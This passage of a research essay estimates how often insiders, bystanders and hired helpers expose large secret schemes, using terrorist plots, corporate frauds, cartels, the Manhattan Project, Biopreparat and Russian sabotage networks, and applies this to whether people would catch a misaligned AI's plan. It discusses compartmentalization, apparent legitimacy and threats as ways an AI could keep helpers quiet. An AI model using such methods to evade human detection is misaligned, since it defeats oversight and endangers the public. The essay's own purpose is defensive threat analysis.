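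Other studies suggest it is probably right. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2017 analysis of 88 far-right incidents from the same American Terrorism Study, by three researchers who had also worked on the START brief, in which successful attacks tended to be by people acting alone. Strom and colleagues found the same after excluding property attacks. Nearly 30% of lone plotters got as far as an attack (about 10 of 35), compared with 16% of groups (8 of 51), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

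Groups that attack repeatedly may also distort the figures, since each attack counts as a separate plot. For example, one individual and one unrelated group together committed eight of the 22 successful terrorist attacks that START's newer database records for January 2023. A few prolific groups of arsonists could have distorted the older database in the same way.

The study of jihadist plots raises a different problem, because the number of people taking part in a plot can be a poor guide to the number who know about it. Two-thirds of those plots involved only one person, but START classified just 14% as the work of true lone wolves, who had no direct guidance and no face-to-face contact with accomplices or supposed sympathizers. The other solo plotters had dealt with someone, and in some cases that person was working for the FBI. Of the lone wolves and possible lone wolves, 63.2% had some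 success, compared with about 21% of all the plots. To estimate the chance of exposure, it seems more useful to count everyone who hears about a plan than everyone who takes part in it.

### Who told the police

A bystander tip is a report from someone outside a plot who saw or heard something. An informant is a person who passes information about a group to the authorities, often for pay or leniency. These were the main ways in which police learned of the mass-casualty plots they foiled in PIRUS-Plots:

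| How police learned of the plot | Share of foiled mass-casualty plots |
|---|---|
| Tip from the community | 33.0% |
| Informant or undercover agent | 24.8% |
| Separate criminal investigation | 13.7% |
| Social media | 9.9% |
| Tip from family or a friend | 9.6% |
| Member of the group | 4.3% |
| Surveillance | 1.9% |

Members of the group, who knew most about these plots, were among the least likely to expose them. Community members, relatives and friends together exposed almost ten times as many.

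This comparison somewhat understates how often accomplices expose plots, because many of the plots had no accomplices. From 2011 to 2021, people acting alone were responsible for 72.4% of the mass-casualty plots and attacks in the database. If two-thirds of the foiled plots involved only one person, tips from members would account for about 13% of the rest. That is three times the figure in the table, but accomplices would still be a minor source.

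Plotters may also try to recruit someone who is already an informant. Jensen and colleagues note that informants are often past offenders or people with known links to extremists, so some may be people a plotter would think of recruiting. Dahl describes four men charged with planning to attack a New York synagogue and a National Guard base. The authorities apparently discovered them when they tried to recruit an informant. In Strom and colleagues' sample, 12 of the 68 foiled plots were first discovered because a plotter had asked an informant or undercover agent to join, and another 12 because a member of the public reported a specific plot.

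Surveillance accounts for under 2% of discoveries in the table but 36.2% of foiled plots in START's jihadist study. Informants come next in that study at 28.7%, followed by community tips at 13.8% and family tips at 3.2%. One reason for the difference in surveillance figures is that American counterterrorism agencies concentrated on jihadists after September 11, 2001. Another is that a single case can fit several categories, since police often start surveillance or send in an informant because of a tip. Jensen and colleagues recorded how police first became aware of a plot, whereas the jihadist study recorded the main way they foiled it.

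Dahl avoided this problem by allowing a case to have several causes. Outsiders thwarted 89 domestic plots in his data. Informants, undercover agents or public tips played a part in 66 of them, and interception of phone calls and online messages contributed to 11. He argues that police usually stop plots because someone tells them precisely what the plotters are doing, and only rarely because an analyst pieces together scattered clues. This supports the idea that people can act as tripwires, but less so for unwitting helpers, who would each have only one of the scattered clues.

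### Recruiting, connections and the odds of success

Jensen and colleagues also tested which features of a violent plot were associated with its success. They used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. Each of the 1,532 entries in their data paired one person with one plot, so a plot with five people could appear five times. They counted a plot as successful if someone used a weapon against the target, regardless of the harm caused, and about 30% of the pairs met this standard.

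The results are given as odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is the number by which a feature of the plot multiplies those odds. For attempts to recruit other people into the plot, the odds ratio was 0.18, which lowers the odds by 82%. Jensen and colleagues write that recruiting made a plot 82% less likely to succeed, but the chance of success falls by less than that. A plot with a 30% chance of success has odds of 0.3 divided by 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 0.18 lowers the odds to about 0.08, which is a chance of about 7%. An 80% chance would fall only to about 42%.

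Connections to other extremists had the opposite effect. Each additional one multiplied the odds of success by 1.26, enough to raise a 30% chance to about 35%. The researchers had expected well-connected people to do better because they can draw on other people's knowledge. So the results are consistent with the idea that old contacts help a plot, while each new person approached could report it. A misaligned AI might have few old contacts to rely on. But the study measured only recruitment into attacks, which is not much like hiring someone for an innocent-looking errand.

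These estimates are uncertain. The standard error for recruiting is so large that the true cut in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 96%. Neither recruiting nor connections had a statistically significant effect on a different outcome, whether plotters achieved their goals.

Acting alone had no clear effect in the model. The odds ratio of 2.14 would favor lone actors, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include no effect, and the estimate for achieving goals favored groups. Together with the doubts about the START brief, this makes it hard to argue that size alone does much to expose a plot, at least within the range of sizes these studies cover. Almost none of the plots were close to as large as those in Grimes's model.

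Some things plotters did before the attack seem to matter more. Expressing a threat had an odds ratio of 0.21. Other behavior that American police ask people to report, such as photographing a site or stockpiling materials, had an odds ratio of 1.02, or practically no effect. That measure only records whether a plotter did any of these things, and 80% of plotters did, so it may miss the difference between two preparatory acts and twelve.

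The START brief does capture that difference, but its count of known preparatory acts is flawed because it relies largely on indictments and other court records. Prosecutors can list every meeting and purchase when an informant has spent a year with a group before the arrests, but after a surprise attack investigators have to reconstruct the preparation and may miss much of it. So a foiled plot may have a long list of acts because the police were already watching. Plots that need a lot of preparation also tend to be harder to carry out, and more can go wrong with them. The fall in success from 68.0% to 23.5% probably reflects both of these effects as well as the chance that somebody notices a suspicious purchase.

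### Why tips and informants may look more decisive than they are

In the same model, the odds ratio was 0.08 for a bystander tip and 0.07 for the presence of an informant. Taken at face value, either would reduce a 30% chance of success to about 3%. Both probably prevent many attacks, but there are good reasons to think these figures exaggerate their effect.

Tips that stopped a plot are more likely to be recorded than tips that police ignored. A tip that leads to an arrest usually appears in the court papers and the news, but if an officer ignores a call and an attack follows, the call may never become public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that police receive tips about 100 plots out of 200. Of the plots with a tip, 20 succeed, and of those without one, 40 succeed. A tip halves the chance of success, and the true odds ratio is 0.375. Now suppose that researchers learn of every tip that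 led to an arrest but only a quarter of the tips that police ignored before a successful attack. They will miss 15 tips and count those plots as having had none. Their data will show 85 plots with a tip, 5 of them successful, and 115 without one, 55 of them successful. The odds ratio in their data is 0.07, which exaggerates the effect of tips. Journalists and official inquiries do search for missed warnings after the worst attacks, so the real bias may be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

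A more basic problem, which Dahl acknowledges about his own study, is that studies of only foiled plots can't show whether tips and informants were just as common in plots that succeeded. Someone talked in 66 of the 89 thwarted plots he studied, but we can't infer from this how likely talking is to thwart a plot.

It is also hard to judge how effective informants are, because a sting operation can help create the plot it stops. In START's jihadist study, the authorities knew about 61 plots from the time someone first communicated an intention to attack, and they let 12 of these run to the last step. In most of those 12 cases, undercover officers had supplied fake weapons and waited until the suspect tried to detonate what he thought was a bomb, or came to collect what he thought were working weapons. An attack with a dummy bomb cannot succeed, so every such case makes informants look highly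 effective. Critics call some of these operations entrapment and doubt that the suspects could have done anything without the government's help. Other suspects might well have found real explosives elsewhere. The records can't show which suspects could have attacked without that help, so we can't use them to work out how many attacks the informants prevented.

### What the people who raised the alarm had noticed

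Most early discoveries came from something a plotter said. Of the 114 jihadist plots for which START could identify the stage of discovery, 61 came to light when someone communicated an intention to attack. Another 20 were discovered later, while the plotters were acquiring weapons, training or settling the details of the plan, and 30 only during the attack itself. Strom and colleagues found a similar pattern in 68 foiled cases. The first clue was a report of a specific plot or threat in 29 of them and a report of suspicious activity in 10. Only one case began with a report of somebody apparently scouting a target, although police campaigns have heavily emphasized that kind of behavior.

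Terrorists often reveal their intentions. In PIRUS-Plots, somebody expressed or implied a threat before 58.1% of mass-casualty plots and attacks, sometimes to friends or relatives and sometimes on social media. A helper who didn't know about an AI's plan would hear no such threat. The bystanders in these cases also knew who was alarming them and could give the police a name. So the share of plots that bystanders exposed probably overstates how often people hired for a small part of an AI's plan would expose it.

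In one well-documented case, a worker discovered a plot while doing a routine job. Dahl recounts that in January 2006 a group of men asked an electronics store to copy a videotape to a DVD. A clerk watched it and saw them chanting and firing what he took to be automatic rifles. He wasn't sure whether it was serious, so he talked it over with his family. He decided that judging the threat was "not my job or decision to make", and the next day he told his managers and called the police. The tape went from local officers to state officials and then to the FBI, which placed two informants in the group and watched it for more than a year. In 2007 the FBI arrested six men, and a court later convicted five of them of conspiring to kill soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey.

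All five premises of the tripwire argument held in this case, but that took a lot of luck. The tape was alarming in itself, the clerk had relatives and managers to consult, and each office that received the warning passed it on.

A warning can also have little effect, even when it is specific. In another of Dahl's cases, the FBI received an anonymous letter saying that eight men from Lackawanna, New York, had gone to an Al Qaeda training camp. The letter included names, and the FBI was watching the men by June 2001, but it treated the matter as urgent only after the September 11 attacks. It arrested them a year later, when one of them sent suspicious emails from Bahrain. They turned out not to be planning an attack, so the delay did no harm.

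## Frauds, cartels and secret programs: how long large schemes stay hidden

Most terrorist plots involve a few people who all know they are breaking the law. Corporate frauds, price-fixing cartels and secret weapons programs can involve far more people, many of them doing ordinary jobs for an organization that looks respectable from outside. A large AI plan might resemble these schemes more closely, with many unwitting helpers and perhaps a few knowing accomplices. Many of these schemes lasted for years, and some continued after people had reported them, so a large number of participants does not by itself ensure that a plan is exposed quickly.

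### Who reveals corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. Employees accounted for 17% of cases, regulators outside finance and journalists for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, for only 7%.

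The employee figure seems low for companies with thousands of staff, and it may be an undercount, because a journalist who broke a story could have had a secret source inside the company. The researchers also credited only whoever started the scandal. Sherron Watkins is famous as the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because the story was already coming out when her information became public.

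Money makes a big difference to whether employees speak up. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds but 14% of those in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million each. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002 had any effect.

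Employees have good reason to want more than protection. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Someone who did one errand for an AI would have less to lose by reporting it, but could expect no reward. The healthcare result shows that the per-person exposure rate can change, since the same kind of employee reports far more often when reporting pays.

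Like terrorist plots, smaller frauds seem to be exposed mostly by the people around them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about cases in which people stole from or cheated their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and many of the rest came from customers and suppliers. Confession was the least common detection method ACFE analyzed.

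The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third came out within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years. Surprisingly, the median was 12 months whether one person, two people or at least three took part. If each participant added the same independent risk, a fraud by three people should last about a third as long as a fraud by one. Larger groups also stole more, with a median loss of $324,000 compared with $55,000 for people acting alone, so there was presumably more for others to notice.

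ACFE suggests that people who collude can get around controls that would stop one person, such as a rule that somebody else must approve a payment. That could cancel out the extra risk of exposure from having accomplices. People may also choose accomplices they trust. Rank made more difference to how long a fraud lasted than the number of people involved. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 23 months for those by owners and executives.

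Having somewhere to report also seems to help expose fraud sooner. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organizations with a hotline or another formal way to report, and 17 months at those without one. Organizations with hotlines probably have better controls in general, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference. In ACFE's cases, people who didn't use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, but many gig workers have neither a supervisor nor a hotline.

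### Estimating the frauds that nobody finds

ACFE's figures and the sample of 216 corporate frauds both leave out frauds that stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many were missed by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the United States until the Enron scandal destroyed it. Andersen's other clients came under much closer scrutiny than other companies for a couple of years, because their new auditors had good reason to check the books carefully and journalists and investors were looking for similar frauds.

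The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had started before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies couldn't have known the extra scrutiny was coming, so it can't have affected whether they committed these frauds.

The estimate depends on the assumptions that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Suppose investigators found fraud at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the other companies. Under those assumptions, the true rate would be 6% in both groups, so normal scrutiny would have caught only a third of the frauds.

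The real data also gave about a third, with a best estimate of 33% and a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This estimate combines frauds that auditors helped expose with cases where companies had to correct their accounts for reasons other than clerical errors. Broader measures gave higher figures, up to 52%.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies holds up fairly well. Before the scandal, they scored no worse on several statistical warning signs of fraud, and from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups had similar rates of detected fraud. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is surely too strong. If new auditors missed some, the true detection rate is below a third. The data also included only 21 of the auditor-detected frauds, and nearly all the cases in this research are allegations that companies settled without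 admitting guilt.

Perhaps two-thirds of these frauds stayed hidden, even though accountants and managers must have handled many of them and could have exposed them. Closer scrutiny roughly tripled the number of frauds found, so the evidence was already there, but nobody with the power to act had looked hard enough. This suggests that funding more inspectors would help, and that insiders are less likely to speak up unprompted than one might hope.

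### Price-fixing cartels

In a cartel, companies that should be competing secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. Cartels are a useful test of how long accomplices keep quiet, because everyone at the center of a cartel knowingly takes part and the scheme has to last for some time to be worthwhile.

Most estimates of the chance of catching a cartel use a model that the economists Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard published in 1991. They assumed that cartels start at random times and that each one faces the same chance of detection every year. That chance is then roughly one divided by the average length of a cartel in years. If detected cartels last ten years on average, the chance is about 10% a year.

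*Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) reviews the American and European estimates and adds one for Spain. The newest estimate comes from Peru, in *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026), which uses cartel decisions going back to 1992. The last column below shows a cartel's chance of lasting five years, as implied by each yearly rate.

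| Place | Estimated chance of detection per year | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1961–1988 | 13–17% | 39–50% |
| European Union, 1969–2007 | About 13% | About 50% |
| Spain, 2011–2018 | 10.7% | 57% |
| Peru, 1992–2024 | 18–31% | 16–37% |

These figures are upper limits on the yearly chance of detection. The model assumes that every cartel ended because the authorities caught it, but some fall apart when members cheat each other, and investigators only learn about them later. If 13 out of 100 cartels end each year and 5 of those collapse by themselves, the chance of detection is 8%. The model also uses only cartels that were eventually caught, and those that are never caught may be better at hiding.

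*A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi, 2011) used a different method, from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist can catch 100, mark them, put them back, and later catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch have marks, the first catch was about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500 fish. Ormosi applied a similar method to companies that the European Commission had caught in more than one cartel, and concluded that the authorities discover less than a fifth of all cartels. This estimate also depends on companies that were caught at least once, so it is another upper limit.

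If ten people know enough to expose a cartel that has a 13% chance of detection each year, each of them has about a 1.4% chance of exposing it per year. That is more than 3,000 times the lowest rate Grimes estimated from government programs. A hundred such people would have a 75% chance of exposing a plan within a year, compared with 0.04% under Grimes's equation. The figure of ten is a guess, and the 13% includes cartels that customers or investigators discovered without an insider's help. Even so, people in cartels seem to be much worse at keeping secrets than government employees, or at least much easier to catch.

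### What happened when the first to confess went free

Part of the reason is that many governments now have leniency programs, which let the first cartel member to confess and hand over evidence escape punishment while the others pay heavy fines. Every member then has to worry that another will confess first.

Leniency soon became a major source of cases. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a paper for the OECD, cites a survey in which leniency applications exposed 45% to 55% of detected cartels in countries such as Canada, Germany and South Korea, and 80% in the European Union. But these are shares of detected cartels, so they don't show that leniency increased the number detected. Many companies also confess only after an investigation has begun.

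Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, compared 20 years of American cases with a model of how cartels form and break up. If leniency makes detection easier, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels are left to find. The American cases fit both predictions.

How well leniency works depends on what the person confessing still has to fear. Peru introduced a form of leniency in 1996, but it protected companies only from administrative fines, and they could still face criminal prosecution. According to Galano and García Oré, nobody applied. Peru stopped treating cartels as crimes in 2008, the first application arrived in 2012, and by 2022 there had been 27. Other things changed over those years too, but few people would confess to avoid a fine if doing so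 meant risking prison.

Whether companies confess also depends on their chance of being caught some other way. Applications for leniency in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. Lapenta suggests several possible reasons, including that some authorities had come to rely on confessions and spent less effort looking for cartels themselves, which gave companies less reason to confess. Applications have since recovered somewhat, reaching 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025).

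This is perhaps the section's most hopeful evidence that an AI's knowing accomplices could be persuaded to come forward. Someone who has broken the law for an AI has a strong reason to stay silent, but a credible promise of immunity for the first person to confess could remove that reason. The promise would have little effect on unwitting helpers, who have nothing to confess.

### The Manhattan Project

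The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of a huge, well-kept secret. The US Army set it up in August 1942, and the public learned of it when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. It employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and many more over its lifetime because of turnover among construction workers.

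Very few people on the Manhattan Project knew what they were building. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, divided the work so that each person knew only their own part, a practice called compartmentalization. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women turned knobs to keep needles in the right range. Many learned from the news about Hiroshima that they had been separating uranium for a bomb. Life magazine estimated soon after the war that no more than a few dozen people had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand others knew it had anything to do with atoms.

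The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that 129,000 people can keep a secret, because almost none of them knew it. It is much better evidence about unwitting helpers. Tens of thousands of people did strange work in towns that didn't appear on maps, and although they must have wondered why, their curiosity didn't expose the project's purpose.

The Manhattan Project's security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information had reached unauthorized people. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press printed a column about Los Alamos, the closed town in New Mexico where scientists were designing the bomb. The column said the physicist Robert Oppenheimer ran the town and guessed at the weapons being developed there. General Groves, who directed the project, was furious, but the column had little effect, partly because newspapers had agreed to a government request not to write about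 atomic research.

Truman had come close to uncovering the project in 1943, when he was a senator leading an inquiry into wasteful war spending. His investigators began asking about a giant plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him it was part of a secret project and asked him to leave it alone. Truman agreed, and learned the details only in April 1945, after he became president.

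By then the Soviet Union knew a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, passed on detailed information about the design of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist who arrived there as a teenager, offered secrets to the Soviets on his own initiative, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also supplied some. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. The United States never charged Hall, whose spying became widely known only in the 1990s.

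Whether the Manhattan Project counts as exposed depends on who had to find out. The secret reached a foreign government within about two years, but that government wanted a bomb of its own and had no interest in stopping the work. Fuchs and Hall leaked secrets out of political conviction, knowing exactly what the project was for. A scientist who discovered that an AI was planning a catastrophe would have at least as strong a motive to tell somebody, and would probably choose somebody who wanted to prevent it.

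### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union kept a large weapons program hidden from its enemies for much longer. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. The following year it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine organization. Its institutes secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people at dozens of sites.

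Western governments suspected the program existed long before they had proof. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The laboratory belonged to another part of the Soviet program. In 1980 the United States publicly raised the possibility of a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

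The first good evidence about Biopreparat itself came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989, about 16 years after the organization began. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. At Grimes's lowest rate, 30,000 people would have about an 84% chance of exposing a secret within 16 years, so the case roughly fits his model. But a single case is a poor test, and many of the staff knew little.

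The program continued after Pasechnik defected. British and American leaders privately confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1990. Soviet officials denied everything, and when Western inspectors visited four sites in January 1991, their hosts hid or explained away what they could. Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in April 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. That was two and a half years after the defection, even though a senior insider had testified and two powerful governments had believed him.

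### What kept people quiet, and what an AI could use

People on the Manhattan Project wanted to win the war, and many had relatives fighting in it. They also faced prison under the Espionage Act if they talked. Biopreparat's scientists had good pay and housing by Soviet standards, and the KGB watched them. Many also thought their work was justified. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek recalls being told that the United States had a secret program too, and believing it. Employees who stay quiet about corporate fraud are usually afraid of losing their jobs.

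A misaligned AI would lack much of what kept the bomb secret. It has no country or shared war to appeal to, and people feel little loyalty to a stranger who paid them $40 for an errand. Governments also punished people for revealing the bomb, whereas the police would usually side with someone who exposed an AI's plan. Some people might still worry about breaking confidentiality agreements, although courts in many countries won't enforce an agreement to hide a crime.

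An AI could frighten people, perhaps by threatening to reveal something embarrassing. But an unwitting helper who is threatened learns that something is badly wrong. Governments could back their threats with prison and constant surveillance, and people like Fuchs and Pasechnik still talked.

Helpers' belief that their work is legitimate is the one thing an AI could easily rely on to keep them quiet, because most people assume that most jobs are legitimate. This belief kept the workers at Oak Ridge quiet with little effort. But unlike loyalty or fear, it disappears once a helper sees convincing evidence that the work is harmful, and there may then be nothing else to keep them silent. This is a good reason to make it easy for workers to find out who is behind a job and to ask someone independent about it.

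### Aum Shinrikyo: warnings from neighbors and from a killer

For the tripwire argument to hold, somebody must also act on a warning in time. On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The police had received warnings about the group for more than five years.

In November 1989, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, his wife and their baby son. Sakamoto was a lawyer who was helping the families of people who had joined the group. Relatives found an Aum badge in the apartment, but the police treated the case as a disappearance. A few months later one of the killers, Kazuaki Okazaki, left the group and anonymously sent the police a map showing where the boy's body was. The police searched the area but found nothing, and they did not recover the family's remains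 until September 1995.

This was about as good a leak as anyone could hope for. Five years before the subway attack, a knowing accomplice wrote to the police and gave them a location they could check. A more thorough search might have broken up the group before it made sarin.

In June 1994 Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people at the time. The police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had called for help and whose wife was among the injured. In July people living near Aum's main compound complained of a foul smell and damaged plants. Soil tests there found traces of a chemical that sarin leaves behind, and the Yomiuri newspaper reported this on January 1, 1995. The police planned a major raid for March 22. Aum's leaders heard about the plan and attacked the subway two days earlier, hoping to disrupt the raid.

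Almost nobody outside Japan was watching Aum before the attack. The staff of a US Senate subcommittee, who investigated the group later in 1995, found that American intelligence agencies had paid it very little attention, even though it had an office in New York and had bought equipment in the United States. In Japan, Aum's legal status as a religious organization made the police cautious, and different local forces each had only part of the information. These problems were not caused by a lack of people willing to speak up.

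### Madoff: a fraud that outsiders reported for years

Bernard Madoff ran what was probably the largest investment fraud in history. He paid existing clients with money from new ones and sent out statements showing profits from trades that never happened. A few of his employees helped produce the false records. Jury verdicts or guilty pleas later established that several of them knew what they were doing, but none reported him.

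In *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), the SEC's inspector general found that between June 1992 and December 2008 the agency had received six substantial complaints from people outside Madoff's firm that should have raised serious doubts about his business. The best known came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst whose employer had asked him to copy Madoff's results. He concluded that the results were mathematically impossible and wrote to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. His 2005 letter listed about 30 warning signs and argued that the business was very likely a fraud.

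The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations in response to these and other concerns. The inspector general found no evidence of bribery or improper influence. Inexperienced staff asked Madoff about the inconsistencies, accepted his answers, and never took the basic step of confirming with an independent party that his trades had happened. Madoff told the inspector general that he had expected to be caught in 2006, after he gave investigators his account number at the central clearinghouse that holds shares for brokers. Nobody followed up on the account number, though a proper check with the clearinghouse would have exposed him.

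Famous failures like these can make the authorities look worse than they are. The SEC receives a very large number of complaints, and most don't describe a giant fraud. An official who reads an accusation against a respected financier has to decide how much time to spend on it without knowing whether it is true. Anyone who receives a report about an AI's odd request has to make the same decision, probably with much less detail than Markopolos provided.

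Madoff's scheme failed because the 2008 financial crisis led clients to ask for about $7 billion that he didn't have. On December 10 he told his two sons, who worked for the firm, that the business was a lie. They informed the authorities that evening, and the FBI arrested him the next morning. By then, investors had lost more than $17 billion of the money they had put in.

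## People recruited at a distance by a handler they never meet

The people in those frauds and secret programs mostly worked alongside colleagues they knew, but an AI's helpers might know their client only as a name in a messaging app. The closest human parallel is the campaign of arson and sabotage that Russian intelligence services have run in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The services pay strangers to do much of the work, and these recruits may never meet the handler who gives them instructions. Ukraine alone detained more than 600 people for such work in a year and a half, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025).

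### How many attacks police stopped

Two think tanks, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC, had linked 110 attacks in Europe to Russia by July 2025. The attackers succeeded in 89 cases and the authorities foiled the other 21, according to *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025).

The numbers in Ukraine are much larger. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, recorded 870 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2025, almost a third more than in 2024. Its annual report, *Звіт про діяльність СБУ 2025* (2026), adds that officers prevented 262 acts while people were still preparing them. A later SBU announcement, *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* (2026), gives figures for part of 2026 (the FSB is Russia's domestic security service). Neither document makes clear whether the total includes the prevented acts, so the table shows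 a range.

| Place and period | Acts recorded | Prevented | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, January 2022 to July 2025 | 110 | 21 | 19% |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 870 | 262 | 23–30% |
| Ukraine, part of 2026 | over 300 | 84 | 22–28% |

Most of the attacks went ahead. The shares foiled are a little higher than the 14.4% of property crimes that American police foiled, and far below the 63.8% for plots to kill or injure several people. That makes sense, since many of the Russian jobs were arson or vandalism. Of the 262 acts that the SBU prevented in 2025, 164 involved homemade bombs, so its officers may be better at stopping the most dangerous attacks.

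All of these figures are rough. Intelligence services don't announce every plot they stop, so the European share is probably too low. The list of attacks is also incomplete. ICCT's *More of the Same* (2026), which updated the think tanks' list, added 41 incidents, 29 of which had happened before the end of the period covered by the first report. Investigators had only later found enough evidence to blame Russia for them. The SBU's figures come from a wartime agency describing its own successes.

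Police do much better after an attack. The SBU says that it and the national police solved 249 of the roughly 300 cases in 2026. Arrests can take more than a year, though. Latvian authorities have charged four people over an arson attack in autumn 2023 and preparations to burn a truck in early 2024. They detained three of them only in spring 2025, when the fourth was already in prison for something else.

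An arrest that comes too late to stop one job could still prevent the helper's later ones. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 of these recruits and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations. An AI plan with many steps might be vulnerable to such an arrest, provided that the police would investigate an early step.

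That condition is hard to meet. People notice a fire whatever the arsonist knew or intended, but a delivery or a rented storage unit gives them no reason to call the police. Even when people notice the act, the police may not find the person who did it. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while ICCT's list has 15 incidents in Germany since February 2022. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but it is hard to tell because, according to ICCT, the authorities rarely identify the culprits.

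### Whom the helpers thought they were working for

ICCT's list now includes 172 attackers. About 95% had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and all but one took part at least partly for money. ICCT identified 26 as supporters of the Kremlin, and all but one of those knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Another 25 were 21 or younger, and many of the young recruits did not know who the real client was. ICCT gives no figure for how many of the rest knew who was paying them.

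Someone who doesn't know the client may still know that the job is a crime. A man who sets fire to a warehouse for a stranger knows he is committing arson, but he may not know that a foreign government wants the warehouse gone. He is an accomplice to the crime but an unwitting helper in the larger plan, so he has a strong reason to stay silent and little to reveal if he talks. Many of the attackers ICCT studied were probably in this position. *Russia’s Crime Terror Nexus* quotes a passage from the think tanks' first report about one case, in which court records showed that a job had passed through at least five people before it reached a 21-year-old who was deep in debt and knew nothing of the wider context.

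People connected to a 2024 fire at a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine knew different amounts about the plan. The organizer, a 20-year-old named Dylan Earl, knew whom he was serving, and ICCT says his group had approached the Russians itself. The people he brought in had never met one another, and Sutherland describes the Russian connection as several steps removed from the fire. Earl pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison. A jury had convicted three other men of arson that summer but acquitted the man accused of driving them there, who denied knowing about the plan. It also convicted a man who could have alerted the authorities to what he knew about a terrorist act, as the law required, but did not.

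Some recruits in Ukraine believed they were working for Ukraine's security service, the SBU. An SBU adviser described a retired soldier who thought he was on an SBU mission and couldn't believe it when its officers detained him (LB.ua, *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports*, 2026). The SBU and the police uncovered dozens of similar attempts in 2026, according to the SBU's *SSU warns* (2026). Someone deceived in this way may notice that the task is strange and still not report it, because they think the authorities already know. A phone number for checking whether a request is genuine would help them more than a general appeal to be vigilant.

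Recruits can also be badly wrong about the danger to themselves. In March 2025 two boys aged 15 and 17 were carrying a homemade bomb near the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk, in western Ukraine, when their Russian handlers set it off remotely. The explosion killed the older boy and severely injured the younger. They had helped make the bomb, so they knew they were doing something terrible, but not that the plan included their own deaths. The SBU now tells school pupils this story, since it gives even a selfish recruit a reason to go to the police.

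### People who refused and reported

Hardly any country counts the people who turn down an approach and report it. Ukraine does, because it has set up ways to report approaches. In late 2024 its security service, the SBU, launched a chatbot for reporting recruitment attempts, which it advertises on billboards, on television and in schools. The chatbot had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025 and more than 18,000 by February 2026. In 2025 alone it received 13,398 messages.

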